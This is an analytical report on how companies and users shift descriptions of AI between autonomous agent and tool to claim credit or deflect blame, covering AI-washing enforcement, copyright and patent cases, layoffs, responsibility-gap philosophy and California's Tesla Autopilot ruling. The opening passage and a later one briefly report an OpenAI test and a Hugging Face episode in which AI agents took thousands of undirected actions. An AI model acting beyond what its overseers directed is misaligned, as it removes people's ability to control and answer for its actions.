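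The lawsuit could also make it clearer whether OpenAI shifted its description. Bonta alleges that before the attack the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight. Afterwards it wrote of actions that no human had directed. The two descriptions differ on who could intervene in the same kind of test, and the stakes had changed between them. But a company that sincerely believed in its controls and then saw them fail would have made the same two statements. Distinguishing between these explanations depends on what OpenAI knew when it gave the assurances. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled an earlier security problem in July did not grasp what the May observations meant, while the state alleges that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

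## Claiming autonomy or tool use to win credit

A company can also misdescribe an AI system when nothing has gone wrong. A company raising money gains from saying its software works alone, because software that needs no staff is cheap to expand. A person who wants a copyright or a patent gains from calling the software a tool. Neither claim leaves an injured person with a reason to sue, so the facts may take years to come out.

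### Workers hidden behind the software

Lawyers and regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing", in which companies overstate their environmental record. In the three cases below, US authorities accused a company or its founder of overstating what its software did.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities say was true | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto, drive-through ordering | Its system eliminated "human order taking" | Workers entered every order in the first version and about 70 percent in a later one | An order to stop breaking the law, with no fine |
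| Nate, online shopping | Its app made purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors made the purchases by hand | Fraud charges against the founder, who pleaded not guilty |
| DoNotPay, legal documents | It was "the world's first robot lawyer" | The company never tested it against the standard of a human lawyer | $193,000 and limits on its advertising |

*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes Presto's ordering system. From September 2022, Presto's own software turned a customer's speech into text and showed it to workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, who typed in the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. The software could not process an order without these workers. Presto's largest customer used a version that ran on another firm's technology, which Presto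 had described to investors as "our technology".

Presto also reported that more than 95 percent of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order that a worker in the Philippines typed in still counted as automated. A restaurant owner might accept that definition, since the restaurant's own staff didn't take the order. Investors had more reason to object, because a company that needs people to type in every order must pay more workers as it grows.

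Presto's executives knew about the problem. In January 2023, one complained that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after learning that the SEC was investigating. The first correction, in October 2023, described the human workers as a way to reach the desired accuracy. In December, the company disclosed that they handled every order at most of the locations that used its own technology.

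These statements meet the conditions for a shift better than any of the earlier examples. In filings up to May 2023, while raising money, Presto claimed that its system had eliminated human order taking. Seven months later, while under investigation, it contradicted this by saying that the same version needed a person for every order. But the second statement was a correction that took credit away from the software without moving blame onto anyone, so the case shows a company overstating autonomy and then retreating when a regulator noticed.

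Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) notes that the SEC imposed no civil penalty because of the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million for an app that was supposed to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. Nate did hire data scientists, but prosecutors say that its AI never learned to complete purchases consistently and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate,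 claiming the rate was a trade secret.

*The First Real Test*, a note on the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that Saniger allegedly put investors' orders first in the queue so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them. After telling investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots", he had his engineers build them. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a news report questioned Nate's AI in June 2022, and the company dissolved in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). He faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts, and the court set a status conference for November 5, 2026.

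Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first case over claims about AI to head to trial instead of settling. A trial might show how much human help makes a claim of autonomy false. Presto and Nate are easy cases if the authorities are right, because people did nearly all the work. A company like Cruise, whose chief executive said its robotaxis needed remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time, is much harder to judge.

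The hidden workers in these two cases did their jobs well enough that customers did not notice them, and the software got the credit. By contrast, Uber's test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, became the centre of attention when the car failed.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it said could write "ironclad" demand letters, draft complaints for small claims courts and challenge speeding tickets. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that brought a case against the company, says in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* that the service was not designed to operate like a human lawyer. The agency also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed its AI could check a small business's website for breaches of the law, and that the company had not hired lawyers to test the quality of its legal features.

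DoNotPay settled without admitting the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. The order, which the FTC finalized in early 2025, lets the company compare its service to a human professional again if it has reliable evidence. That condition treats a claim of autonomy like any other performance claim, which the seller should be able to prove.

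Companies made similar claims before the AI boom. Quinn Emanuel compares these cases with that of the truck maker Nikola, which released a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope. Nikola paid a $125 million penalty. Investors reward technology that appears to work, most recently AI. Three cases can't show how common the practice is, but shareholders are filing more class actions over AI claims, with 7 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

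### Two ways to claim an AI picture

US copyright law has the opposite effect because it protects only what a human created. Anyone may copy the parts of a picture that a machine produced by itself. An artist who wants to own the whole picture therefore has to present the AI as an instrument. Two men have described their software in opposite ways in challenges to the U.S. Copyright Office.

Computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that came from a system he built, called the Creativity Machine. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine", listed the machine as its only author and named himself as the owner. The Office refused the application because no human had made the picture.

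Thaler's side argued that nothing in the Copyright Act requires a human creator, that the law has accepted companies as authors for more than a century, and that protection would encourage people to build and use creative AI (*Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a page by the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the case). A federal appeals court rejected these arguments in March 2025 (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

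Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts, and it won first place at the Colorado State Fair. He called the AI a tool and listed himself as the work's author. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports his argument that using AI is no different from using a camera. He relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a nineteenth-century case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a photographer could be an author.

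The U.S. Copyright Office argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite result, while Midjourney determined what the picture looked like. It cites Midjourney's own documentation as evidence that prompts could not control the details, and it considers how much effort Allen put in irrelevant. The Office accepted that Allen added his own creative work when he altered the image in Photoshop. It says it would have registered those changes if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney generated, but he refused.

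Allen had a lot to lose from a disclaimer, because it would have left the image under his retouching unprotected. His comparison to a camera is also better than the Office allows. Photographers often take hundreds of frames, keep one, and do not control everything in it. But a photographer usually decides where to stand, what to include and when to press the button, and those decisions shape the image directly. Allen's prompts shaped his image less directly, since Midjourney could produce many different images from the same words. The main question in the case is whether 600 rounds of rejecting images and rewording prompts add up to control.

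The case was still pending in a Colorado federal court in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The ruling may not settle the question of control, because courts defer to an agency's findings of fact. Allen could lose because the Office's decision was reasonable, even if the judge would have decided differently.

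Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that in April 2025 Allen hired the lawyer who was already representing Thaler. The same lawyer has argued that one client's machine was the sole author and that another client's machine was like a camera. The two positions are compatible, because the systems and pictures are different and a lawyer argues each client's case. Both would lead to legal protection for pictures made with AI.

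A user can be responsible for an AI image without owning it. Musk said that users who order illegal images from Grok will face the consequences. By the Office's reasoning, those users would not be the images' authors. Copyright depends on who decided what the picture looks like, but someone can be blamed just for asking for it. The credit–blame asymmetry in the psychological research would predict this difference.

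Copyright applicants have a reason to understate what the AI did, and the Copyright Office depends largely on what they tell it. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it said it had registered thousands of works made with AI. These counts include only works whose AI use the Office knew about, and nobody knows how many applicants didn't disclose it.

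Mukherjee and Chang propose that the law treat human and machine contributions as equivalent when nobody can separate them. That would remove the reason to hide the AI's part, but it would also protect work in which the human's share was small. When a computer-generated work has no human author, a 1988 provision of British law treats the person who made the arrangements for it as the author. Under that rule, someone in Thaler's position could truthfully say that a machine made the picture and still own the copyright.

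### Inventors and the Patent Office

Patent law also requires a human inventor. A federal appeals court ruled this in 2022, after Thaler named another of his AI systems as an inventor. Schneider (2026) writes in *The Final Word?* that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the copyright case ended, at least for now, Thaler's attempts to win protection for AI-generated work.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has since made it policy to describe AI as a tool. Under its 2024 guidance, examiners asked whether a person had made a significant contribution to an invention, using a test designed for human co-inventors. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and told examiners to treat AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. When one person works with an AI, examiners now ask whether that person conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite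 and complete idea of it in their own mind.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the fourth suggestion works. The chemist could describe this as "I used software to screen candidates" or "the software proposed the molecule", but the first makes a much stronger patent application because it treats the AI as an instrument and keeps it off the list of inventors. That description does not establish whether the chemist had the idea. If the chemist did not, the molecule may have no inventor, and an examiner who sees only the application would struggle to tell.

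### Sharing the credit for research

Researchers who write reports with AI also have to decide how to describe its role. Mukherjee and Chang discuss OpenAI's DeepResearch, an agent that produces reports with citations. The user decides that the research is needed, sets its direction and uses the result. The agent chooses which sources to trust, how to weigh conflicting information and how to structure the report. Mukherjee and Chang rank it above an amanuensis, a person who takes dictation, but below a collaborator.

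On that account, "I researched this with an AI tool" leaves out many of the choices behind the report, and "the AI researched this" leaves out the person who wanted the answer. A researcher could avoid both omissions by saying who framed the question, who picked the sources and who checked them.

Outsiders would struggle to check such a statement. Two researchers who ask DeepResearch how well climate policy works may get different reports, one based on economic models and the other on political feasibility, so repeating a request would not reveal what the agent contributed the first time. The best evidence would be the full record of the researcher's exchanges with it.

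### Layoffs attributed to AI

An employer can also say that AI now does work its staff used to do, and give this as the reason for job cuts. Investors may take this as a sign that the technology works and that costs will fall. Staff hear that a machine made their jobs unnecessary, which draws attention away from other possible causes, such as weak sales or managers who hired too many people. The company can use the same description to win credit with investors and excuse the cuts to staff.

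US employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or less than 5 percent, according to the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of businesses in its region, published in September 2025, only 1 percent of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. Although the first figure counts jobs and the second counts firms, both suggest that AI explained a small part of the layoffs that year.

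Employers may also answer differently when they have to give the reason on an official form. In March 2025, New York State began asking companies that file mass layoff notices whether AI or other automation had contributed. According to press reports that summer, none had said yes. Either AI had not contributed to those layoffs, or companies were more willing to mention it in an interview than to a government agency.

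Amazon's statements show how loosely a company can connect AI to job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in a message to staff that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to the company's culture. The statements do not contradict one another, because the June statement was a forecast and the October message did not say that AI had replaced anyone. Jassy played down AI's role to investors, which doesn't fit the idea that companies save the AI explanation for them.

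The managers who decide on the job cuts remain responsible for them even when AI has taken over the work. They made the cuts intentionally, so under the path model of blame, the judgment depends on their reasons. Outsiders could test the claim that AI took over the work by finding out who does it a year later. If the company has hired contractors in another country, the jobs have moved and the AI has received credit for work that people still do.

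## Other explanations for the changing descriptions

A company that calls its product autonomous in an advertisement and a tool in court may be trying to win credit in one case and avoid blame in the other. But its marketing staff and lawyers may have written their descriptions separately, the product may have changed in between, or people may have used a vague word like "autonomous" in two senses. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in how the descriptions change.

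| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Strategy | The same people describe the same function differently when the stakes change, and the change favours them |
| Separate speakers | Advertising and legal papers differ all the time, including in years without a failure |
| Real differences | The descriptions agree once the comparison covers one version, setting and date |
| Vague language | People with nothing at stake vary just as much, and in no particular direction |

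### How well each explanation fits

The best evidence that a company's description was strategic is an internal message showing that people there knew it was wrong. A Presto executive complained in one that the company advertised its accuracy while its AI did none of the work. Outsiders rarely see such messages unless a regulator or a court demands them. Strategy explains other cases poorly, such as Andy Jassy telling investors that AI was not behind Amazon's job cuts.

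Tesla's warnings fit the explanation that separate departments describe the product differently, because they appeared at the same time as its bolder publicity. ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive themselves* reports that when Tesla briefed the regulator on a free trial of Full Self-Driving, it stressed that its manual, on-screen messages and a YouTube video tell drivers to stay vigilant. This doesn't clear the company, because its executives could read both the warnings and the publicity, and they chose to keep both after the regulator objected. Separate departments also can't explain why Railway's chief executive described the PocketOS deletion in two ways within days, though he may have learned more about it in between.

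A company's departments don't always contradict each other. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US hearings on AI oversight, notes that IBM and Google advertise agents that can act for users with little or no oversight. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes an IBM ethics document that treats the "autonomous nature" of agents as a risk to people's ability to think critically and act independently. IBM described agents as autonomous both times, once as a selling point and once as a danger. The same study quotes Palantir, which says AI is most effective and "most defensible" when it assists human decisions rather than replacing them. Palantir wasn't responding to a failure when it described AI as a tool, and it linked that description to culpability.

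Real differences in how AI systems operate explain more of the changing descriptions than critics usually allow. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents*, a "high autonomy" system does every task by itself in certain circumstances, with a human overseeing it otherwise. A seller can truthfully call such a system independent one day and supervised the next. But these differences can't explain Presto's filings, which contradicted each other about the same version of the same product.

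Ordinary language about machines is also loose. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant reserve the word for a rational being that can give itself moral law. A juror can therefore take an engineer's use of the word to mean something closer to Kant's sense.

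People who know how computers work also disagree about how to describe them. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students in California. Seventy-nine percent said that computers can make decisions, and 45 percent said that they have intentions. Whether or not they thought computers make decisions, nearly all the students reasoned that computers follow rules or lack free will. One called following a strict algorithm a decision, while another said that the programmer had already made the decision. The students gained nothing from either answer, so this much variation can arise without a motive. However, the sample is small and old, and it included nobody with a product to sell.

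*Autonowashing*, a paper on vehicle automation by Liza Dixon, finds that descriptions often overstate what the technology can do, whereas vagueness alone should produce mistakes in both directions. Gizmodo quotes Dixon's definition of the term as a gap between how "media and marketing" present the automation and its actual abilities and need for supervision. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that everyday terms such as "hallucinating" ascribe human qualities to software, and that the more people humanise AI, the easier it becomes for its creators to dodge responsibility. Most people who use these terms are not trying to shift blame.

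### Could "the AI decided" be an honest report?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines create responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by stating what the machine will do. If a candle sets fire to a house during normal use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, its maker is.

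A learning machine can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so its maker can't write a manual that states exactly what it will do. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't predict any particular trip, and the lift can't learn without making errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the maker for the executive's delay. If so, the claim that "the system decided, and none of us could have known" may be true.

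The argument fits current systems only in part. Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, so the model doesn't change its rules with each customer. But it is still true, as Matthias observes, that people can't read what a neural network has learned from its internal numbers and can only test how it behaves. *Operational Agency* offers a newer version of the argument, in which human and machine contributions become so entangled that nobody can map them. The paper still proposes a way to trace culpability.

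The most common reply is that someone made a choice earlier. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without properly advertising their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative, because society can't do without learning machines. That may be true of exploring Mars, another of his examples, but it is a weak excuse for an AI refund agent. The shop could lower the payment limit or ask an employee to approve each refund.

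Matthias's example of a cancer test shows a different problem. The test's designers made it unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. He thinks they chose correctly and therefore should not be blamed for a false alarm. But a good reason for a choice is a justification, and in the path model of blame, a justification is an answer given by someone who is responsible for the choice.

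In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) applies this reply to the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent over several days, and no human directed them individually. DeBardeleben still writes that "human choices defined the episode" and, like Hannes Cools, objects to the phrase "went rogue".

Some philosophers think the problem lies in the concept of a responsibility gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about misaligned control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

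The hardest case for these replies is an agent with no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical system that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no living person to hold responsible, although somebody built it to run without an owner. The companies in the cases so far still exist and can answer questions, so "nobody could have predicted this action" doesn't excuse them from explaining why they released the system.

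### The computer as scapegoat

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, lists her four barriers to accountability in a case study of the Therac-25 radiation accidents: many people share in making a system, people accept "bugs" as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

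Her scapegoat argument starts from the fact that computers do jobs that people used to do and be responsible for. When something goes wrong, the computer is the nearest cause, and people who have found one explanation tend to underestimate the part that humans played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet for a shooting, because a bullet causes harm but intends nothing. A company can benefit from this without planning to, because its audience stops looking for the people responsible.

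Friedman and Millett's interviews show why the audience might stop asking questions too soon. About a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer for an error, such as a radiation overdose, and 96 percent of their reasons cited its part in the events that led to the harm. When students blamed people, 80 percent of their reasons cited a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Both kinds of reason can be true of the same error, but a listener who accepts that the computer caused the harm may never ask whether the hospital was careless.

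### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham described a more specific wrong in 2019. "Agency laundering", a term modelled on money laundering, means hiding one's own responsibility by mixing one's actions with those of a technology or process. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham set five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The party is morally responsible for some area of activity.
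2. It gives another process, person or body a causal role in that area.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities to that process, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. It thereby obscures how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of events for which it is responsible.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, a department chair who wants to abolish a subject appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, then tells the angry staff that the committee decided. If she had appointed the committee because she believed in democratic government, she would have owed the staff an explanation only for appointing it, and the last condition would not be met.

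The conditions distinguish between two similar practices at Uber. The company's app reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, and a spokesperson openly said that this was meant to keep them driving. Rubel and colleagues don't count these reminders as laundering. The app also predicts higher "surge" fares to draw drivers to an area, though the higher fares can disappear as more drivers arrive. Uber's chief executive said "The market is setting the price", which Rubel and colleagues count as laundering because it hid the company's part in designing the system.

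Laundering doesn't require a lie. In 2017 reporters found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target a category of users called "Jew hater", and an executive replied that the company never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues accept that the reply was true but still call it laundering, because it didn't explain why Facebook had built a system with so little supervision. Outsiders can therefore apply the definition by judging whether an explanation is adequate, without proving a motive. But the definition blurs the difference between someone who schemes to avoid blame and a company that merely gave a poor answer.

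Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but warn that claiming that such a gap exists can itself be laundering. They imagine a maker that sells a learning toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. If the toy then injures a toddler and the maker says the learning process was too opaque to predict the injury, the maker obscures its own decision to sell the toy.

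Air Canada's defence seems to meet all five conditions. The airline put the chatbot on its website as a source of information, disclaimed responsibility for the chatbot's answers and told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it wrote that its models had acted without direction but also disclosed that it had run the test without the usual safeguards, which is part of an adequate account. OpenAI's defence would be weaker if a court accepted California's allegation that the company kept most of its incidents from the public.

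### What studies of corporate language measure

No published study appears to have compared how the same companies describe AI autonomy in advertising, earnings calls, safety filings and court papers. The closest studies either examine one kind of document or compare a company's words with its investments.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines the annual reports that companies file with the SEC. The share that mentioned AI rose from 13 percent in 2020 to 51 percent in 2024, and the average number of AI-related sentences in those reports rose from about five to about nine. These counts show that AI has become a standard topic, but they don't show whether companies call it autonomous or a tool.

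*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of AI washing in China, explains that early researchers counted AI-related words in annual reports and earnings calls, while later ones compared this talk with patents, research spending or the share of employees in AI jobs. Companies can get around a word count by writing cautiously while exaggerating in slides and promotional graphics, so Li and Zhang (2025) used software to check whether images and text matched. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) also checks claims against patent filings, job adverts, research spending and records of computer purchases, which are harder to fake than a press release. These methods can catch a company like Nate that has little working AI, but they would miss a company with excellent AI that gives buyers and judges different accounts of it.

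### How a study could pair statements

A study of shifts would start from a list of products, such as every driver-assistance package and software agent on sale in the United States on a given date. For each product, researchers would collect the company's statements about who or what controlled one version, all made within, say, six months. For each statement, coders would then record who set the goal, who chose the steps, who could intervene and who granted the permissions, answering "a person", "the system", "both" or "not stated" each time. The coders should not know where a statement came from or whether the product had failed.

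Under the test for a shift, two statements would conflict only if, for the same question about the same function, the answer was "a person" in one and "the system" in the other. Comparing each product's advertising, earnings calls and safety filings in pairs would give three comparisons, so 200 products would give 600. Each product that reached court would add three more.

Coders will disagree, and the study would have to report how often. When a second person recoded 28 percent of Friedman and Millett's interviews, the two coders agreed on 96 percent of the students' judgments but only 74 percent of their reasons. Legal prose would probably be harder to code, because lawyers often write it to leave questions open.

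Timing would help to separate the explanations. If 80 percent of advertisements and 30 percent of filings attributed the driving to the system both before and after a crash, the steady gap would suggest that different speakers describe the system differently. If the share of advertisements fell to 50 percent after the crash but stayed at 80 percent for similar products without a crash, the company probably changed its language because of the crash. Researchers would still need to check whether it had also changed the product. Even if it had not, the company might have been correcting an exaggeration, as Presto did, rather than escaping blame.

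### Which cases become public

The known cases are a poor guide to how often companies and users shift their descriptions, because most became public only after something went wrong, a regulator investigated or someone sued. Lawyers for injured people also look for the boldest advertisement to contrast with the most cautious manual.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI agents and 50 of them, or 5 percent, give incompatible accounts of their agents' autonomy. If 40 percent of those 50 end up in court but only 2 percent of the other 950 do, the court cases will involve 20 companies that gave incompatible accounts and 19 that did not. Someone who read only those cases would conclude that about half of all companies give incompatible accounts.

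The bias can also run the other way. Medsker and Virmani observe that Jake Moffatt could challenge Air Canada because the harm was distinct, the victim and the cause were easy to identify, and a tribunal was available. When a failure spreads small losses over thousands of people, or passes through several companies' systems, perhaps nobody sues or compares the statements. A description that successfully moves the blame may also discourage the lawsuit that would have exposed it. Settlements, such as Tesla's with the Mendoza family, remove further cases.

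Starting from a list of products would fix part of this problem, but court papers would still exist only for companies that someone had sued. Mandatory safety filings are a better source because they don't depend on lawsuits. They are less useful when a company can withhold the narratives, as Tesla did with its robotaxi crashes.

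## Rules on what a system may be called

Some governments restrict what a seller may call its product, so that the description can be challenged before anyone crashes or sues. The concern is that a name can earn the seller money while leaving the user with the risk. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla typically charges $99 a month for Full Self-Driving. An owner who takes the name literally may pay for it and stop watching the road. If the car crashes, Tesla can point out that the driver had agreed to supervise it.

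The Center for Auto Safety (2019), a consumer group, made this argument in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers. The group wrote that misled customers would probably use Autopilot "differently than they would if Tesla were more honest". The evidence for this claim about behaviour comes mainly from surveys.

### What drivers think a name allows

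The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers in late 2018 about the names of five Level 2 systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that each participant answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, without being told which carmaker used the name or what the system did. The table shows how many thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel.

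| Name | Carmaker | Thought hands-off driving was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% |
| Driving Assistant Plus | BMW | 27% |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi and Acura | 21% |

About 800 people judged each name, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between Autopilot and the next name. Participants were also much more likely to think they could safely read a book, text or look at the scenery while using Autopilot. Six percent thought they could nap while using it, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

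The random assignment makes this good evidence that the names created different expectations. But "Autopilot" had been in the news for years and many participants had probably heard of it, so their answers may reflect Tesla's publicity, including Musk's predictions, as well as the word itself. A new company using the same name might not get the same result.

The survey also shows that a name can lead people to underestimate what a system can do. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, because it used a camera to check that the driver was looking at the road. Only 27 percent of participants thought hands-off driving was safe with it.

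People who own the cars know more about a system than its name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a later survey of about 600 owners who regularly used Super Cruise, Autopilot or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, roughly 200 for each system. Fifty-three percent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users.

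Super Cruise came first among owners, although its name had raised only modest expectations among drivers in general. Cadillac's television commercials showed drivers patting their laps and clapping along to a song, and the system does allow hands-free driving. IIHS suggests that both design and marketing contributed to the differences. Owners of the different systems also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from those of the car, the commercials and the type of people who buy Cadillacs.

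A polling expert hired by Tesla also found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Tesla's German survey had found that about 7 percent of drivers thought the car could drive itself. The figures are compatible if many people overestimate the system without thinking that it needs no driver.

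These studies measured what people said they believed. A more direct test would be to put drivers in identical cars, tell half that the system is called "Autopilot" and half that it is called "Assisted Driving", and record how long each group looks away from the road.

### What California accused Tesla of

The California DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021 and filed a formal accusation in July 2022. Its *Accusation* (2022) cites written marketing, mostly on Tesla's website, that the department observed on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. It objects to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two longer passages. One said the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The other told buyers they would only need to get in and tell the car where to go, and that the car would later park itself.

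The legal basis was ordinary advertising law, which bars carmakers and dealers from making untrue or misleading statements. The DMV didn't have to prove that any particular driver had read the website or crashed because of it. It asked for Tesla's dealer licence to be suspended or revoked, and for restitution to anyone who had lost money. A parallel case concerned Tesla's licence to manufacture cars.

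Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer saying that the features then available required active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla treated this as a defence, but the DMV argued that a disclaimer does not cure a misleading claim by contradicting it. The DMV's view has some force, because buyers who read both statements have to guess which to believe, and those who read only the name never see the disclaimer.

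Tesla's lawyers also argued at a hearing in June 2024 that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case before hearing the DMV's evidence. Tesla said that the First Amendment protected its statements and that the DMV had taken them out of context, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025) reports. It also objected on procedural grounds that it was entitled to a jury, according to Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025).

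The free-speech defence could not succeed unless Tesla also showed that its statements did not mislead people, because US law does not protect misleading commercial speech.

### The judge's finding

The hearing took place over five days in July 2025, and the judge issued a proposed decision that November. The table lists the main findings, as reported in Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but it quotes the decision directly.

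| Statement | Tesla's position | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | The word suggests an aircraft system, which still needs a pilot | Not "unambiguously false", but Tesla used its ambiguity to mislead |
| "Full Self-Driving" | No reasonable person would take it literally | "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" |
| "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | A statement about the future | It was in the present tense, so it described the cars on sale |

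Tesla was right that pilots have to supervise autopilots, as the investigation of Air France Flight 447 showed. But the judge asked what a reasonable customer would think, and most car buyers have never flown a plane. A reasonable buyer could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need constant attention.

The third finding bears on whether Tesla contradicted itself. Its website said that the person in the driver's seat needed to do nothing and also that they had to supervise. These statements, made about the same package in the same period, conflict unless the first is about the future, and the judge rejected that reading. But the same customers could see both, so Tesla was not changing its description when the stakes changed.

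A better candidate for such a shift is what Tesla told the DMV. Electrek reports that California found Tesla was saying different things to the public and to the department. Tesla would have had different incentives with each, since buyers pay more for autonomy, while a maker of autonomous cars needs permits to run them on California's roads. Electrek doesn't quote the statements, so it's unclear whether they differed on who was supposed to control the car.

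### The penalty and the new names

The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but the judge saw no reason to think the company would otherwise stop. Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, builds around half a million cars a year, so a 30-day shutdown could have meant building about 41,000 fewer cars. The judge refused restitution because the case had not established how much customers had lost.

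On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the DMV amended its accusations in November 2023.

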